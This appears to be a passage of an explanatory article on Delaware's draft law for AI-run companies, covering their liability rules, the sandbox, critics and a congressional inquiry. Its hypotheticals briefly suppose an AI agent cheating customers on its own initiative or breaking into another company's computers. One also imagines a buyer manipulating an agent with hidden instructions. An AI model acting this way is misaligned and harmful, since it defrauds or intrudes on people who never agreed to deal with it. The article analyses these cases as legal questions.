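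The drafters didn't explain this exemption. It would help the Sandbox Committee meet its 30-day deadline, and litigation over admission could take up much of a 30-month program. Those are reasonable arguments for keeping appeals short, but weaker ones for having none. They also don't justify having both exemptions together. If decisions were published, the public could at least see whether the Sandbox Committee was treating applicants consistently, and a judge could check this in private if courts could review them.

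The Department of State declined to answer questions about the proposal and its arrangements with Norm Ai, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the AIC.

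### Utah and Texas

Delaware would not be the first state with an AI sandbox. The White House has encouraged the idea even while trying to override state AI laws it considers burdensome. At a congressional hearing in 2026, a Utah congressman praised his state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, replied that he wanted more states to create sandboxes, according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides*.

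Utah set up its office under the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. The office negotiates a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company it accepts. As originally enacted, the law allows terms such as lower fines or time to fix a violation before the state imposes a penalty. Each agreement can last up to 12 months and be extended once for another 12. Delaware's draft offers broader relief, since it could excuse a company from a law altogether.

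The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 is closer to Delaware's approach. It lets approved participants test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain state licenses or authorizations, and the state can extend that period for good cause. Participants remain subject to the act's prohibitions, such as its ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm. The state's technology agency runs the sandbox in consultation with an AI council.

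Neither state requires participants to create a new kind of company or limits tests to business customers. Delaware could have done the same and let existing companies test AI agents under temporary waivers. Its draft instead ties the sandbox to the AIC, so a company that wanted only relief from a licensing rule would still have to put an AI agent in charge of a separate legal entity.

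## Companies run by AI agents: the proposed liability rules and the objections

Chapter 81 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill sets out how an AIC would work and who would pay if its AI agent caused harm. An AIC would resemble a limited liability company with a single owner, except that an AI agent would run it. The owner, called the member, would usually not have to pay the AIC's debts. Critics object to this protection more than to any other part of the draft, and the wording leaves some doubt about how much it covers.

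### How an AIC would work

To form an AIC, the member would file a certificate containing a reasonably detailed statement of the company's purpose. The company could have any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not for profit. It could sue and be sued in its own name and do whatever its stated purpose required, such as signing contracts or owning property. It would pay the state $1,000 a year in tax, and its name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it.

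Chapter 81 would let an individual be an AIC's member, but the sandbox admits only entities, so in practice another Delaware company would own each AIC. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, but the draft doesn't prevent it from owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The Sandbox Committee could refuse to admit that arrangement.

The AI agent would manage the business and have to document each of its actions in a signed record. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The member could retrain or modify the agent, and would need to update the company's operating agreement only if the change made the agreement's summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training incorrect.

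Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. But section 81-702 allows only the member to start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. An agent might notice that a customer hadn't paid, but the member would have to decide whether to sue.

### What an AI agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. This difficulty also matters in deciding whether a company is liable for its AI agent's actions. According to LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs applies only when the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud). A court might doubt that an AI agent can commit one.

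To deal with this, Section 81-103 would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. For example, if an agent sold a restaurant company an oven and described it as safe despite having a recall notice in its files, the buyer would not have to prove what was going on inside the model.

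The phrase "can derive" could cover a lot, because a capable model can work out many things that nobody has asked it about. The draft doesn't explain whether or how an AIC could rebut the presumption.

The presumptions also don't settle every dispute over a contract. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, argues that the draft's duties on capital, record-keeping and disclosure don't determine whether a particular contract binds the AIC. The draft does make the manager an agent of the company in the legal sense, so courts could apply the ordinary rules on when an agent's acts bind a business. Those rules developed for people, though, so a court would have to decide how they apply if a buyer used hidden instructions to trick the software into selling a truck for a dollar.

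### When the member would have to pay

The member's protection depends partly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". Section 81-102 requires the AIC to meet all five of these conditions:

- it can continue as a going concern
- it has sufficient capital for its type of business
- it can pay its debts as they come due
- its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum capital amount
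- its cash and similar liquid assets at least equal that minimum

The Secretary of State would set the minimum. The draft gives no figure and doesn't specify whether a company selling software would need as much as one operating heavy machinery.

Under section 81-303, the member would not owe the AIC's debts merely for being the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of a harmful act, a claimant also couldn't hold the member liable solely on the ground that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. If the AIC was undercapitalized then, the claimant could make those arguments but would still have to prove them.

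The member is liable in two cases even if the AIC had enough capital. The first is if the member used the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law. The second is if the member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. The draft's definition of "willful" also covers someone who did not know, but should have known, that the conduct was of a prohibited kind.

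Neither exception clearly covers an agent that starts cheating customers on its own initiative while doing the kind of business it was set up to do. The member hasn't obviously "used" the AIC for fraud, and the presumptions about knowledge apply to the agent and the AIC but not to the member. The claimant would probably have to show that the member itself did something wrong, such as ignoring warnings or deploying an agent it had barely tested. Section 81-302 allows such a claim, because membership does not protect anyone from liability under other laws for their own conduct.

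### A hypothetical $1 million judgment

The member must also keep the AIC adequately capitalized, which could undo much of the protection. The following example is hypothetical because nobody has set the minimum capital.

Suppose the minimum capital is $250,000, and an AIC with $400,000 in cash and no debts meets the other conditions. Its agent then harms another business, and a court orders the AIC to pay $1 million. The shield seems to protect the member, because the AIC had enough capital when the agent acted and neither exception applies. The injured business could collect at most $400,000, leaving $600,000 unpaid.

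But to be adequately capitalized, the AIC would now need assets of more than $1.25 million, the judgment plus the minimum, so it is short by more than $850,000. Section 81-402 requires the member to contribute whatever is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized. Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the AIC for those contributions and lets a creditor enforce the obligation on the AIC's behalf. If the injured business enforced it successfully, the AIC could pay the whole judgment, mostly with the member's money, and have just over $250,000 left.

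The text supports arguments for both the member and the creditor. The member could cite section 81-303, under which a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. The creditor could reply that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation, and that the power to enforce this duty would be of little use if it disappeared whenever the AIC owed a lot of money. No provision establishes which section prevails.

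The member could also dissolve the AIC at any time. Section 81-604 would then limit what claimants can recover from the member to the assets the member received from the AIC after dissolution, which in this example would probably be nothing. The creditor would argue that the member owed the $850,000 before it dissolved the AIC, and the draft doesn't resolve this either.

The answer affects companies as well as the people they might harm. A member can lose only what it has put in if its own reading is right, but if the creditor's is right, owning an AIC could be riskier than owning an ordinary LLC, whose owners don't normally have to add money after a loss unless they have agreed to. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, noted that the law professor Ann Lipton had also questioned whether an AIC would provide the intended protection.

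The draft allows but does not require an AIC to buy insurance, which could cover some of the gap. Insurers might also need new products. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims over decisions made by the people who run a company, but in an AIC, software would make those decisions. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC arguably an entirely new challenge for these insurers.

### The case for the AIC

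Supporters start from Callahan's argument that AI agents are already doing business and that nobody is clearly accountable for them. He told the June meeting that technology companies would operate whether or not Delaware acted.

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, developed this argument in *Fortune* on 14 July 2026. They began with "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", a 2023 essay that Nay co-wrote for *Science*. The essay argued that several states' laws don't clearly prohibit a company run entirely by an AI agent. Patibanda-Sanchez had told the Commission in 2025 that an agent probably couldn't start an LLC, but the essay was about running one.

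Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez concluded that the state should give such systems a legal form instead of trying to ban them. An AIC would have a name, an owner and its own money, so an injured business would know whom to sue. They compared it with the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation, which were controversial at first and later became common. They warned that without an accountable legal form in the United States, the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court could reach.

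Some legal scholars have independently reached a similar idea. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", owned by humans and run by AI. According to the article, courts can't hold anyone responsible until they work out which AI system did what, which can be difficult when many copies of a model are running at once. A registered company with its own records would give courts a starting point.

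The AIC would be voluntary, which is a problem for Delaware. If existing law already allows an AI agent to run an LLC, a company that dislikes the AIC's capital requirements and disclosures could use an LLC instead. Chapter 81 wouldn't prohibit this. The sandbox would then attract businesses willing to be supervised, but not the anonymous operators that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez worry about.

Delaware also has a financial motive, because it relies heavily on company fees and a new type of company would bring in more. It is trying to keep its position after Elon Musk and others attacked its reputation as a place to incorporate. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs the University of Delaware's center for corporate governance, told WHYY that the state "would be irresponsible to ignore this".

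The sandbox would raise little revenue. If 20,000 AICs paid the annual tax, the state would collect $20 million, about 1 percent of the more than $2 billion a year it now collects from companies. Delaware would gain much more only if the AIC became permanent and popular, or if the experiment persuaded more ordinary companies to choose the state.

### Objections to the shield

In a Bloomberg Law article that WHYY quoted, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez said in the same article, "We're not trying to shield liability." She said the aim was to define where liability falls when something goes wrong.

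That is hard to reconcile with the account of the drafter, Zeberkiewicz, who said that companies' incentive to enter the sandbox would be to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. He compared it to an LLC, which people form so that they are not automatically liable for the business's debts. Patibanda-Sanchez is right that the draft makes the AIC itself clearly liable, but it also limits claims against the owner.

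The comparison with an LLC also leaves out the personal liability of human managers. A customer defrauded by a manager can usually sue the manager as well as the company, which gives managers a reason to behave and the victim a second source of money. An AI agent has no money of its own and can't go to prison. If the AIC's funds ran out, the victim would need a claim against the member, or perhaps against the developer of the underlying model. Chapter 81 doesn't protect the developer unless it is also the member.

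Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot. Jenkins asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough", then said he didn't believe a company would do that in the real world. The draft doesn't ban it, so the safeguards would be the Sandbox Committee's judgment and federal nuclear law, which Delaware can't waive.

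Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, made a broader criticism. He told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-run companies and questioned whether the state should push ahead. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez had listed the sandbox's protections in *Fortune*, including screening, capital requirements, warnings to counterparties and the power to shut an AIC down.

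These protections would help a business that was considering a deal with an AIC, since it could read the warning and decline. They would do less for a company that never chose to deal with one. If an agent broke into that company's computers while looking for customer data, the company would have received no warning and agreed to nothing, but the AIC's limited liability would still apply. Ordinary limited liability has this problem too, but here the state would be extending it to a technology whose failures it is still trying to understand. Raising the minimum capital or requiring insurance for risky businesses would answer part of Bruner's objection.

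### Norm Ai's role

Norm Ai sells software that helps companies comply with laws and regulations by encoding the rules into AI systems. It reached a valuation of $1.2 billion in June 2026, the same month as the draft bill, according to The Innovation Attorney. In *Fortune*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai" was developing the framework for industry's involvement with AICs. Norm Ai (2026) also published the article on its website.

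The company could profit if the plan succeeds. An AIC would have to document its agent's every action, stay within its stated purpose and prove that it had obeyed any rules the state hadn't waived. The draft doesn't require an AIC to buy compliance software, but a company that had helped design the framework would be well placed to sell it.

The *Fortune* article disclosed that Nay runs the company, and it invited other companies building AI agents to help develop the framework. It is also normal for a state to consult people who understand the technology. But the Department of State would not tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had. It is also unclear how much of the bill the company influenced, since Zeberkiewicz was the principal drafter. Publishing any contract, and Norm Ai's comments on the draft, would let legislators judge the company's role.

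### The congressional inquiry and the bill's status

The US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform raised similar concerns in October 2026. Its chairman, James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for details of safety assessments and industry's involvement. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee announced an investigation into the initiative's "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI.

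Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter. No fuller answer from Delaware appears to be public.

Comer may not be able to pursue the matter for long. Democrats take control of the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, will chair the committee. He has been preparing to investigate the president's family and associates (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). Garcia could continue the Delaware inquiry or let it drop.

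WHYY expected Delaware lawmakers to take up the bill after they return in January. The draft's sponsor line is still blank. Its heading refers to the 153rd General Assembly, whose term ended with the November elections, so a member of the new legislature will have to introduce it. As of early December 2026, the AIC exists only in the draft, so nobody can form one.
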